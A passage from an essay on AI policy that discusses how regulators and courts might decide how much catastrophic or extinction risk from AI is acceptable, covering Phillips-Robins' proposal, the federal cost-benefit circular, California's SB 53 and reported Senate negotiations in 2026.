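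That argument proves less than Phillips-Robins needs. Taking the subway shows only that a commuter thinks the chance of an attack is below some level, which could be one in a million or one in a billion. For a technology that might cause extinction, the decision can depend on that difference. Phillips-Robins partly concedes this and warns officials against relying only on calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

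The proposal gives catastrophes no extra weight. It also groups extinction with disasters that kill tens of millions, on the ground that "often, only the numbers are different". Equivalence theorists would agree with this reasoning, unlike further-loss theorists.

The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 version, which Phillips-Robins had wanted to amend. The circular applies to regulations, not to a company's decision to release a model.

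A company can comply with SB 53 without saying how much risk is too much, but Congress may yet require someone to make that decision on the public's behalf. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported in September 2026 that senators were discussing a duty on developers to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks", and a power for the government to block some releases, with a role for the federal courts. To block a release, the government would have to persuade a judge that the risk was too high, and the judge would need a standard for that, such as a probability, a comparison with the benefits or an extra weight for catastrophic harm.
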